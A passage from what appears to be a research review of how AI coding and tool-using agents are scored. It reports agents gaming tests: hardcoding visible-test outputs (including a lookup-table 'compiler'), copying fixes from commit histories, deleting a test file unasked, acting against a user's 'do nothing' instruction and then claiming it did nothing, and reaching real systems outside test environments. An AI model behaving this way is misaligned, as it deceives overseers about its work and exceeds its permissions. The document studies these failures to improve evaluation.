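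The largest gaps also grew with program size, measured by the length of a reference solution. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about eight points for each doubling. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so the trend is a poor guide to any particular task.

The most blatant case came from a task to build a C compiler. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

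An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher. The hidden tests were enough to show that the procedure had kept the worse program. The same could happen when a weak supervisor's reward decides which attempts training reinforces.

The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is a poor measure of quality by itself. On the compiler task, some programs had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests. The hidden pass rate is the better ground truth, and the gap only shows how much the visible pass rate overstated it.

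### Does a gap mean that the agent gamed the tests?

Honest errors can make code pass a smaller share of hidden tests than visible ones, because combined features are harder to get right than single ones. *SpecBench* therefore infers too much when it treats any positive "reward hacking gap" between the two pass rates as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. Suppose each visible test needs one feature, each hidden test needs four, and an honest programmer's code handles each feature correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the visible pass rate will be 95% and the hidden pass rate 0.95⁴, or about 81%, which is a gap of 14 points without any gaming. Larger programs also have more features that can interact, so honest errors could produce some of the gap's growth with code size.

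Khalifa and colleagues state explicitly that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. They trained models on their arithmetic puzzles, then gave them ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests each. Two programs that one of these models wrote show why the test results can't settle the matter:

- One program had to add up the squares of a list of numbers. It checked whether the list was one of the two in the visible tests, returned the stored answer if so, and otherwise returned 0.
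- The other program had to calculate how long a series of attacks would leave a target poisoned. It used a general method but mishandled attacks that overlap, which none of the visible tests included.

Both programs pass the visible tests and fail on other inputs. Only reading the code can show that the first is a trick and the second an ordinary bug. Khalifa and colleagues used a small language model to make this distinction, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators (Cohen's κ between 0.60 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Based on the model's labels, hacks made up 41% of one coding model's visible-test passes after reinforcement learning, up from 4% before any fine-tuning.

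Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, went through the suspicious cases by hand. They gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. For each problem they hid a random 30% of the tests, up to ten. Fourteen attempts passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test:

| Explanation | Attempts |
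|---|---|
| Hacking, such as storing the expected answers | 7 |
| A shortcut that works only on some inputs | 3 |
| A correct method that runs too slowly | 3 |
| A missed special case | 1 |

Half of the fourteen were therefore hacks. But five of these seven came from nine problems with faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several correct outputs. On the other 145 problems, nine attempts passed only the visible tests, and two of them were hacks. Faulty tests can cause the hacking that a gap is supposed to detect, because an agent may be able to pass them only by storing the expected output.

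The hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test on 64 of the 145 sound problems, but three of those 64 programs were false passes. They relied on shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general, and the tests covered too few kinds of input to catch them. In some other attempts, Claude Code stored the answers to only a few of the visible tests and failed others. A researcher who looks for hacks only among successful attempts will miss these.

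The two benchmarks use different methods to select hidden tests, and each method has a drawback. Gabor and colleagues split one set of tests at random, so the hidden tests are about as hard as the visible ones, and a program that fails only the hidden ones is easy to notice. But if the original set lacks a kind of input, both parts lack it too. In *SpecBench*, the hidden tests cover behaviour that the visible ones leave out, which makes them more thorough but also harder. A gap between visible and hidden scores can therefore reflect the extra difficulty.

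*SpecBench* includes an experiment that helps separate difficulty from missing feedback as causes of the gap. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden tests unchanged. On the database task, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could write the shared code once the visible tests rewarded it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. If missing feedback were the only cause, the added tests should have narrowed the gap on every task.

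*SpecBench* answers the objection that its hidden tests are simply harder. They add no requirements beyond the specification, so a program that meets the specification should pass both the visible and hidden tests, as each task's reference solution does. This is a good reason to count a hidden-test failure as a real failure, but it doesn't show why the program failed. *SpecBench* reports that the agent in the database example wasn't deliberately hacking, and that deliberate exploits were rare among the programs its researchers classified.

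The claim that the tests add no requirements is also hard to verify. A reference solution shows that someone can pass the tests, but not that the specification alone contains enough information to pass them. Of the 299 hidden tests for the C compiler, 61 check that it rejects invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The visible tests cover the features of valid programs. Rejecting invalid code is part of a C compiler's job, but the 61 tests don't combine features that the visible tests check separately.

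Those 61 tests can determine the result. *SpecBench* also scored a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, for a different purpose and against different tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs, and nearly the whole gap came from its failure to reject invalid programs. That failure is a real defect, but the developers never targeted the visible tests, so the gap isn't evidence that anyone gamed them.

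The reason a program fails often doesn't matter when scoring a weakly supervised agent. If the supervisor rewarded a program that doesn't work, the reward was too high whether the cause was a trick or a bug, and the over-reward gap counts both. The cause matters when a developer decides what to do next, because an agent that stores answers needs different treatment from one that makes mistakes on difficult programs.

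### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

On benchmarks built from real code changes, a program that fails hidden tests is often correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

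One flawed task was to make a diagram tool show the types that programmers declare in their code. The project's developers had written a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests imported it by name. The task description doesn't mention this name, so a correct solution with a differently named function fails before the tests run. In another task, the developers had fixed three problems with a mathematical function in one pull request. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

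The audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. In 2025, before the audit, Brand and Denain inspected 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, and estimated that 5% to 10% of all tasks were invalid. The audit shows that this estimate was too low.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents ran tests and inspected the repositories, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated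 that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit found four main kinds of defect, which don't all distort scores in the same direction:

| Defect | What happens | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details of implementation that the instructions don't mention | False fail |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests check requirements that the agent could not reasonably infer | False fail |
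| Misleading instructions | An agent that follows the instructions fails the tests | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes because the tests don't check the rest | False pass |

Low coverage was the hardest of these to agree on. The engineers chose it as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the AI agents chose it for 4.1%, or about 30.

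The way auditors select tasks affects which errors they find. The audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that a model often failed, which works well for finding tests that reject correct code but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong code, because a task with such tests tends to look solved. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro used broader evidence, but this included records of failures, and the 445 tasks it didn't flag received neither of the closer reviews. The number of false passes could therefore be higher than the audits suggest.

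The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers are right that 249 tasks are broken, the other 482 make up only 66% of the benchmark, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. It may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered the published fix from its training data, or submitted incomplete work that the tests accepted.

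We can't tell how the 587 passes divide between broken and sound tasks. At one extreme, the model passed all 249 broken tasks and only 338 of the others. At the other, it passed all 482 of the others. Its pass rate on the tasks not judged broken therefore lies somewhere in this range:

$$\frac{587-249}{482} \approx 0.70 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{482}{482} = 1.00$$

The broken tasks can't account for all of the progress. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% means about 417 more tasks were passed. Even if 249 of these were broken, at least 168 were not, an improvement of about 35 percentage points on the tasks not judged broken. Some of that improvement could still come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions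 from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes.

A benchmark's operators could narrow the range considerably by publishing a separate score for the tasks that passed an audit. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard include this score, the audit's results, a list of the hidden requirements that the tests assume, and checks for leaked solutions. An experimenter who uses such tasks to score a weakly supervised agent could likewise report the over-reward gap both on all tasks and on those that passed the audit.

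### What passing the tests leaves out

Even a sound set of tests examines only the finished code. *The Verification Horizon* measures how much this can hide. Its researchers trained a coding model on tasks of the SWE-bench kind, once with tests alone and once with an additional monitor that read each trajectory and penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the original pull request. They scored both versions on three benchmarks:

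| Average over three benchmarks | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The version trained without a monitor scores nearly eight percentage points higher on the tests alone, but 20 points lower if flagged passes count as failures. Counting every flagged pass as a failure may be too harsh, since an agent that looked up the fix might have found it unaided, and the monitor can make mistakes. Whether a copied fix is a false pass also depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The copied code repairs the bug, but it's little evidence that the agent could repair a bug nobody has fixed yet.

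Hidden tests can also miss side effects. In experiments by Gabor and colleagues, Gemini CLI solved at least five problems correctly and then, without being asked, deleted the file containing the test program. The hidden tests still passed because they checked only the solution. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed, and Brand and Denain cite work showing that some patches pass these tests but break other parts of the project. Running all the project's tests would catch some of this damage, but not damage outside the code, such as a deleted database.

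The tests also don't measure maintainability, which is how easily other people can understand and change the code. A program that repeats a calculation in ten places passes the same tests as one that defines it once, but anyone who changes the calculation later has to update all ten copies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has had project maintainers review patches that pass the tests.

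Some requirements appear in neither the specification nor the tests. *The Verification Horizon* notes that the purpose of a code change may depend on offline discussions, a project's habits or what its maintainers expect. Snorkel AI designed *Senior SWE-Bench* to cover part of this gap. Its instructions resemble short messages between colleagues, and its scores combine tests of correct behaviour with measures of quality based on how the project's existing code is written. For tasks that add a feature, an AI agent follows expert-designed procedures to write tests adapted to each submitted solution.

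Adapted tests can accept a correct solution that fixed tests would reject because its functions have unexpected names. But what counts as correct is then no longer fixed before the attempt, and an error by the agent that writes the tests becomes an error in the score. Testing for unstated practices can also look exactly like the underspecified instructions that OpenAI counted as a defect. Such a test is fair only if a competent engineer could have learned of the practice from the repository, and someone has to judge that separately for each task.

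## What does a check of the final environment state prove?

An agent that issues refunds or books flights changes someone's records instead of producing a program that can be tested, so an experimenter compares those records with what the task required. A pass proves that the checked records ended up in a state the task's author accepts. It doesn't prove that the agent used acceptable means or left everything else alone.

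### Comparing two snapshots

Srivastava (2026), in *CFAgentBench*, built simulated versions of 35 programs that a construction company's finance staff might use, including accounting software, email and bank portals. Every attempt follows the same sequence:

1. The benchmark creates a fresh copy of the programs that the task needs and loads the same starting data.
2. It saves a snapshot of their contents.
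3. The agent uses the programs' tools until it stops.
4. The benchmark saves a second snapshot and lists every difference from the first.
5. A grader compares these differences with the changes that the task requires and the changes that it forbids.

Suppose a customer of an online shop receives a broken kettle. The agent has to prepare a $40 refund for order 1042, leave it for a manager to approve, and tell the customer the amount. The shop's table of refunds is empty at the start. The task's author requires one new row in it, for order 1042, with the amount 40.00 and the status "pending". The author forbids any other new refund, any refund with the status "paid", and any change to the customer's orders. In each of the following attempts, the agent tells the customer that a $40 refund is awaiting approval:

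| What the agent did | Difference between the snapshots | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared the refund | One pending refund of $40 | Pass |
| Nothing | None | Fail: the required change is missing |
| Prepared the refund and cancelled another order | One pending refund of $40, one cancelled order | Fail: forbidden change |
| Paid the refund immediately | One paid refund of $40 | Fail: forbidden change |
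| Prepared two refunds of $20 | Two pending refunds of $20 | Fail, though a manager might accept it |

Without the list of forbidden changes, the third attempt would pass. An agent could then succeed by making many changes that happened to include the right one. The last attempt may be a false fail, because the author didn't foresee that an agent might split the refund.

Srivastava's grader first checks for the required changes, then for forbidden ones, and then searches the agent's reply for any facts the task asked for. Two further layers can check whether the agent called a particular tool correctly and have a language model judge the quality of the agent's writing. The benchmark's reported results use neither of these layers, so no language model took part in the grading.

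For payments, the grader needs a log as well as the snapshots. The simulated payment tools record the agent's request in this log without transferring money, and reply that the request is awaiting a person's approval. An agent that carries out a payment instead of leaving it for approval fails, even if the payment was correct.

The comparison works only if nothing but the agent changes the data. Srivastava fixes the simulated clock and the random numbers so the same starting data always produce identical snapshots. This is harder with real applications. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real files, calendars, email, reminders and notes. A separate AI agent rebuilt each task's environment twice from a clean state and compared the snapshots before accepting the task.

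Srivastava also ran two scripted agents on all 40 tasks that had working graders. One repeated a known correct solution and passed every task, and the other did nothing and failed them all. These controls show that each task is solvable and that doing nothing isn't enough to pass, but not that the grader would accept a different correct solution.

A pass is also evidence about only one attempt. Srivastava gave DeepSeek-V3.1 five attempts at each task, with the settings that should make its output most repeatable. The model passed 67% of attempts, but passed all five on only 38% of tasks.

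### Why the agent's reply is not enough

A check that searched the reply for "$40" would have passed all five refund attempts. Liang and colleagues found missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to applications in 95.4% of failed runs. An agent that makes such an error can still report that it finished the work.

Some tasks require an answer in words, so the grader has to check the reply. But a loose text match is easy to satisfy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten agent benchmarks, including τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. On 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, the grader accepts any reply that contains certain text from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes.

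A stricter rule can prevent this. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) describes a set of simulated Indian payment, tax, travel and customer-support tasks. On its refund tasks, the reply must state the refund amount and no other sum in rupees, so a list of every possible amount fails. The graders also recalculate each outcome from the simulated records and ignore what the agent claims about its own costs or success.

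### What happens between the start and the end

For *NFTBench*, the benchmark of agents that trade digital ownership tokens, researchers compared three ways to grade the same attempts on a simulated blockchain:

- A **final-state check** examines whether the goal holds at the end, along with any conditions on the final state.
- A **before-and-after check**, which the researchers call endpoint grading, also looks for unauthorised differences between the first and last states.
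- A **full-trajectory check** replays every transaction and applies the task's rules throughout.

All three also check whether the agent ended correctly, by declaring the task complete, declaring it impossible or asking the user a question.

An approval shows why the third check can matter. The owner of a token can approve another account, such as a marketplace, to move it. Suppose that a task forbids new approvals, and the agent grants one to a marketplace and then revokes it:

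| Moment | Owner | May the marketplace move the token? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alice | No |
| After the first transaction | Alice | Yes |
| After the second transaction | Alice | No |

The first and last rows are identical, so comparing them can't reveal the approval. In between, the marketplace could have taken the token.

The researchers measured this weakness by planting faults in correct solutions. The table covers the faults that an agent could commit with the tools it had:

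| Planted fault | Trajectories | Caught by final state | Caught by before and after | Caught by full trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending away an asset without permission | 285 | 6 | 285 | 285 |
| Granting and then revoking an approval | 254 | 0 | 15 | 254 |
| Acting before asking a required question | 13 | 0 | 12 | 13 |

The final-state check missed most of the lost assets because they weren't part of the task's goal. In 211 cases, the fault was sending away a tiny amount of currency. Comparing the balances before and after caught all of these losses, but it missed 239 of the 254 temporary approvals. It caught the other 15 on tasks where the agent should have asked a question before acting. On those tasks, the check also examined a count of the account's transactions, which should not have changed.

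The same researchers wrote the full-trajectory check's rules and planted the faults, so its perfect record mainly shows that the program enforces its own rules.

Agents also make such mistakes unprompted, though much less often than these planted cases might suggest. The final-state check accepted 63 real attempts that the full-trajectory check rejected. The before-and-after check made the same error on 23 of the 3,184 attempts that the researchers could replay for it.

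In one attempt, the user asked GLM-5.3 Flash to approve the exact price of a token, buy it and send it to another person, but to do nothing if any part was impossible. The agent saw that the price was 6,000 and the user had only 5,000. It approved the payment anyway, and the purchase failed. It cancelled the approval, granted it again and cancelled it again, then reported that the task was impossible and that it had carried out none of it. The marketplace was left with no permission to spend, as it should have been, but the agent had broken the user's instruction to do nothing.

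If we treat the full-trajectory check as the truth, the 63 errors were 2.5% of the attempts that the final-state check passed and 8.5% of the 744 real failures. They raised no model's overall score by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking.

Errors of this kind may be more common where procedure matters more. Bathla cites a retail banking benchmark, TauIndianBankBench, which also checks that the assistant took every required step and made no unrequested change. Depending on the model, 6.5% to 12.0% of sessions passed a check of the final records despite breaking one of these requirements. For example, if an assistant must look up a customer's identity before it transfers money, skipping the lookup leaves the same records as doing it. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't catch this error either, because the assistant omitted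 a required action.

A full-trajectory check needs rules about intermediate steps, and people can disagree about those rules. Two NFTBench tasks ask the agent to revoke some approvals and leave a collection's transfers locked. The reference solutions unlock the transfers, revoke the approvals and lock the transfers again. One reviewer objected, but one of the benchmark's authors decided that "leave" applied only to the final state. Under the reviewer's reading, the reference solutions would break the rules.

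### Passing by doing nothing

Some tasks have no acceptable solution, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. In τ-bench, for example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks are like this. An agent passes these tasks if the database remains unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies passes them all. On the airline tasks, that agent scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

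This is a particular risk with weakly supervised agents. If a supervisor happens to reward polite refusals, training may produce an agent that refuses everything, and it would still pass 38% of the airline tasks under a final-state check. Reporting solvable and unsolvable tasks separately would reveal the problem, because the agent would fail every solvable task that requires a change.

A benchmark can also require evidence that the agent understood why it should refuse. Bathla counts a refusal as a failure unless the agent gives the correct reason. NFTBench gives equal weight to tasks that the agent should complete, declare impossible or ask about, so an agent that always ends the same way can't score above one third.

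Scripted agents are an easy way to test such safeguards. Bathla's standard is that agents that read nothing should solve no more than 25% of a set of tasks. On the 50 payment tasks, two such agents solved none and a third solved two. On the tax tasks, a script that read everything but made two deliberate mistakes still scored 80%, so those tasks do little to separate careful agents from careless ones.

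Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a set of design rules, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Under its rules for state checks, the task's author should accept every state that a successful agent could produce, examine parts of the environment that should stay the same, and choose a target state that trivial changes are unlikely to reach. The case of the two $20 refunds breaks the first rule, and the unsolvable airline tasks break the third because their target state is the starting state.

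### How often do checkers reject correct work?

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The attempts on four of them came from AgentRewardBench, a collection that also compares rule-based verdicts with those of experts. The audit counted a verdict as wrong if the agent had in fact completed the task, or if the task was impossible in the environment provided:

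| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (workplace software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

These percentages don't all measure the quality of state checks. Dong and colleagues attribute WebArena's errors to how it matches answers. In one case, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum and was still marked as failing. AssistantBench also compares answers, but its wrong verdicts came from obstacles on the live web, such as a page that checked whether the visitor was human.

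OSWorld and WorkArena are better evidence about state checks. OSWorld's checks examine files and application settings, and they rejected eight valid solutions that differed from the expected one. One broken task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. WorkArena's checks examine particular records and fields. The audit found no wrong verdicts in 24 WorkArena attempts, but that is a small sample. If one in ten of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of this size would still contain no wrong ones about 8% of the time.

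The audit's own verdicts can also be wrong. Two language models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every attempt on which the models disagreed. The other 46 verdicts are based only on the two models' agreement.

Because Dong and colleagues audited only failures, they couldn't find any false passes. Suppose an agent attempts 100 OSWorld tasks, and the checker passes 43 and fails 57, with the same errors as in the audit. Crediting the eight rejected successes and removing the two broken tasks gives 51 successes out of 98, or 52%. But if eight of the 43 passes were also false, the true rate would be 43 out of 98, or 44%. An audit of failures alone can only raise an agent's score, so correcting the score requires sampling the passes too.

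Checkers can also become less accurate over time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed their addresses, layouts or functions. The checks looked for page elements that no longer existed, so they underestimated one leading agent's success rate on these tasks by 28 percentage points. A benchmark that keeps frozen copies of websites avoids this problem, but the copies gradually become less like the sites people use.

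Correcting a checker can change scores by more than the difference between two models. After Bathla fixed errors in Navital Gym's graders and tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's total rose from 264 to 315 out of 321, Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 256 to 302, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 177 to 205. Some errors remained. For example, the instructions for the payment tasks didn't specify that the grader would read only the top level of a structured answer. Accepting answers nested one level deeper would raise Haiku's score on those tasks from 26 to 32 out of 50 and leave the other models' scores unchanged.

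### When the environment itself is wrong

A state check relies on the environment still containing the results of the agent's actions. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) shows how scoring can break this assumption. τ-bench's scoring function saves a fingerprint of the agent's database, then resets the database and runs a reference solution in it to find the expected state. The saved fingerprint keeps the reset from affecting the first verdict, but the function never restores the agent's database.

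Chen's own software scored each attempt a second time, after the session had ended:

| Moment | What the database contains | What the scoring function compares |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | The agent's result | Nothing yet |
| First scoring | The agent's result, then the reference result | The agent's result with the reference result |
| Second scoring | The reference result | The reference result with itself |

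Under the second scoring, an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check. The fault was in how the two programs worked together, and it doesn't affect scores from τ-bench's first reading.

Chen had recorded 4,320 attempts and couldn't repeat them exactly, so the correction relied on replaying the agents' tool calls in a clean database. All 33,402 tool outputs matched the originals, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. Attempts passing the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%.

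The error also changed which agent appeared best. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.0% to 64.4%, and from first to third among four agents. Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% but moved into first place, although its lead over second place was too small to be reliable. Because the correction ranged from 24 to 34 points, subtracting the same amount from every agent's score would not have fixed the comparison.

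Simple tests of the scoring function can catch this kind of fault. Chen's tests check, among other things, that scoring leaves the environment unchanged, that an agent that does nothing fails, and that the reference solution passes. Chen planted faults in the scoring of τ-bench's airline tasks and shop tasks, which share scoring code, and of an artificial task set written for the study. The tests caught 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and task set in which the faulty scoring behaved measurably differently from the original. The tests don't check whether text matching is too lenient, and the corrected scores still depend on τ-bench's text matching, which can accept a reply that contains the required number only as part of a longer one, such as 54 in 154.

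Tools can also misreport what they did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the descriptions of 34 tools in four benchmarks with the tools' code. The clearest mismatch was in MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent tries to add or change a record, the tool returns a message that the request was accepted and "executed successfully", but the records stay the same. The benchmark's designers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but they didn't tell the agent.

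MedAgentBench's grader accepts the success message as evidence that the change took place. It doesn't read the record back in any of the 150 tasks that require a change. The best published success rate on these tasks, 71.33%, therefore measures whether agents sent requests with the right contents. That may still be a useful skill to measure, but a check of the final state would fail every attempt, because the required change never appears in the record.

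In another benchmark, τ²-bench, a tool that adds data to a mobile phone plan is supposed to refuse if the line is suspended, but that check was disabled in the code. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and an $80 bill. They then altered the reference solutions to 1,120 tasks so that each suspended the line before adding data and reactivated it afterward. All 1,120 altered solutions received full marks with the faulty tool and failed with a repaired one.

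Those altered solutions are evidence that the grader can reward a forbidden action, but not that agents often take it. None of the original reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any published score is wrong for this reason.

Comparing an agent's final state with a reference solution's may not reveal faults in a tool that both use. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the tool that cancels a reservation never makes the seats available again. The agent and the reference solution use the same tool, so their final databases match even though both are wrong. An experimenter can find this fault only by testing the tool separately, for instance by cancelling a booking and counting the free seats.

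### Effects outside the environment

Snapshots cover only the systems the experimenter included. Srivastava's simulated email program records messages instead of sending them, so the grader can examine actions that would otherwise affect the outside world. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach outside systems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that agents in some of its tests had reached real systems outside the environments built for them. Comparing the simulated environment before and after such a test would miss anything the agent changed elsewhere. Detecting those changes requires records of the agent's network connections or reports from the owners of the affected systems.

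## How far can experts judge an agent from a sample of its trajectories?

Experts who read a trajectory usually agree on whether the agent finished the task. They agree much less on where a failed attempt went wrong, and several reviewers can miss the same mistake. A few hundred randomly chosen trajectories are enough to estimate a success rate to within about five percentage points, but not to rule out misconduct that happens once in a thousand attempts.

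### How an audit works

Suppose the bug-fixing agent made 10,000 attempts in the last stage of its training, and its developer wants to know how many really worked. The developer has a computer draw 200 attempts at random, since a person picking by hand tends to choose memorable ones. The developer then removes anything that shows which model wrote each patch or what reward the supervisor gave it, because a reviewer who knows that a patch received 0.95 may search less carefully for faults.

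*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems in mathematics. It gave each of the 39 solutions a random animal name, and only the editors knew which system had written it. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions, with at least two experts on each. The referees could ask one another to clarify a mathematical point but had to reach their own judgments.

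Reviewers also need the task, the complete trajectory and the finished work. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six researchers who study web agents examined each agent's screenshots, actions and written reasoning. They could open the website when they couldn't answer a question from the screenshots.

At least two reviewers should record a verdict before they see anyone else's. *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopted this rule while collecting step-by-step labels for 305 computer tasks, because labelling one task took 5 to 20 hours and experienced reviewers struggled to comment thoroughly on so much finished work. Each reviewer labelled the task alone before comparing the two sets of labels.

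A model's suggestions can undermine an annotator's independence as easily as a colleague's can. The failed attempts in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged about 65,000 tokens (short pieces of text), so Claude Opus 4.6 first marked passages that might contain errors. The human annotators could move or reject any mark, but they probably paid less attention to errors in unmarked passages. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the reviewer could see a program's labels and, for 67 of 90 trajectories, confirmed all of them in one step. We can't tell from those confirmations how often a reviewer would have chosen the same labels without seeing the program's.

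The last step is to settle disagreements between reviewers. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers of phone agents discussed each disputed attempt until they agreed on a label. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) used a third annotator, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) took the majority of three. Discussion lets one reviewer point out a screenshot the other overlooked, but the more confident reviewer may prevail even when wrong. The developer should also keep the original verdicts, which are needed to measure how reliable a single reviewer is.

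### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In March 2026, METR published a study of patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 issues in three projects. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests and 31 had failed. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

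The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches without knowing which patches people had written. The projects had merged all of these patches years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small remaining problems.

METR used the human patches to adjust for this strictness. It divided the AI agents' acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent whose patches the maintainers accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. Without the adjustment, the agents' pass rate on the tests was on average 34.9 percentage points above their acceptance rate. With it, the gap was 24.2 points. Together, these figures imply that about 57.6% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 22.7%:

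$$57.6 - 22.7 = 34.9 \qquad\qquad 57.6 - \frac{22.7}{0.68} \approx 24.2$$

The division assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. It also depends on an acceptance rate of 68% among only 47 patches. That rate has a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty.

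Neither gap measures the hidden tests' false-pass rate, because maintainers rejected patches for different reasons. Some patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so they are false passes by any definition. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These are false passes only if the task was to write a patch that the project would accept, so reviewers should record the reason for each rejection.

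Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches differed between models, which a single acceptance rate would not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work in response to a maintainer's comments. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally accompany a review, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. This may have made them less suspicious of code that didn't work. They may also have recognised some of the human patches. All the models are more than a year old, so the figures don't describe current agents.

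### Experts, rules and a model judge on the same attempts

Lù and colleagues compared expert verdicts with two cheaper sources of truth. They collected 1,302 attempts by agents built on four models, covering 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. An expert decided whether each attempt had achieved the goal, caused side effects or gone round in circles. The researchers then compared the verdicts on success with the benchmarks' own rules and with language models acting as judges. On WebArena's simulated websites, the success rates were:

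| Agent's model | Experts | Benchmark's rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules understated every agent's success, and the model judge overstated it. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put Qwen2.5-VL nine points behind.

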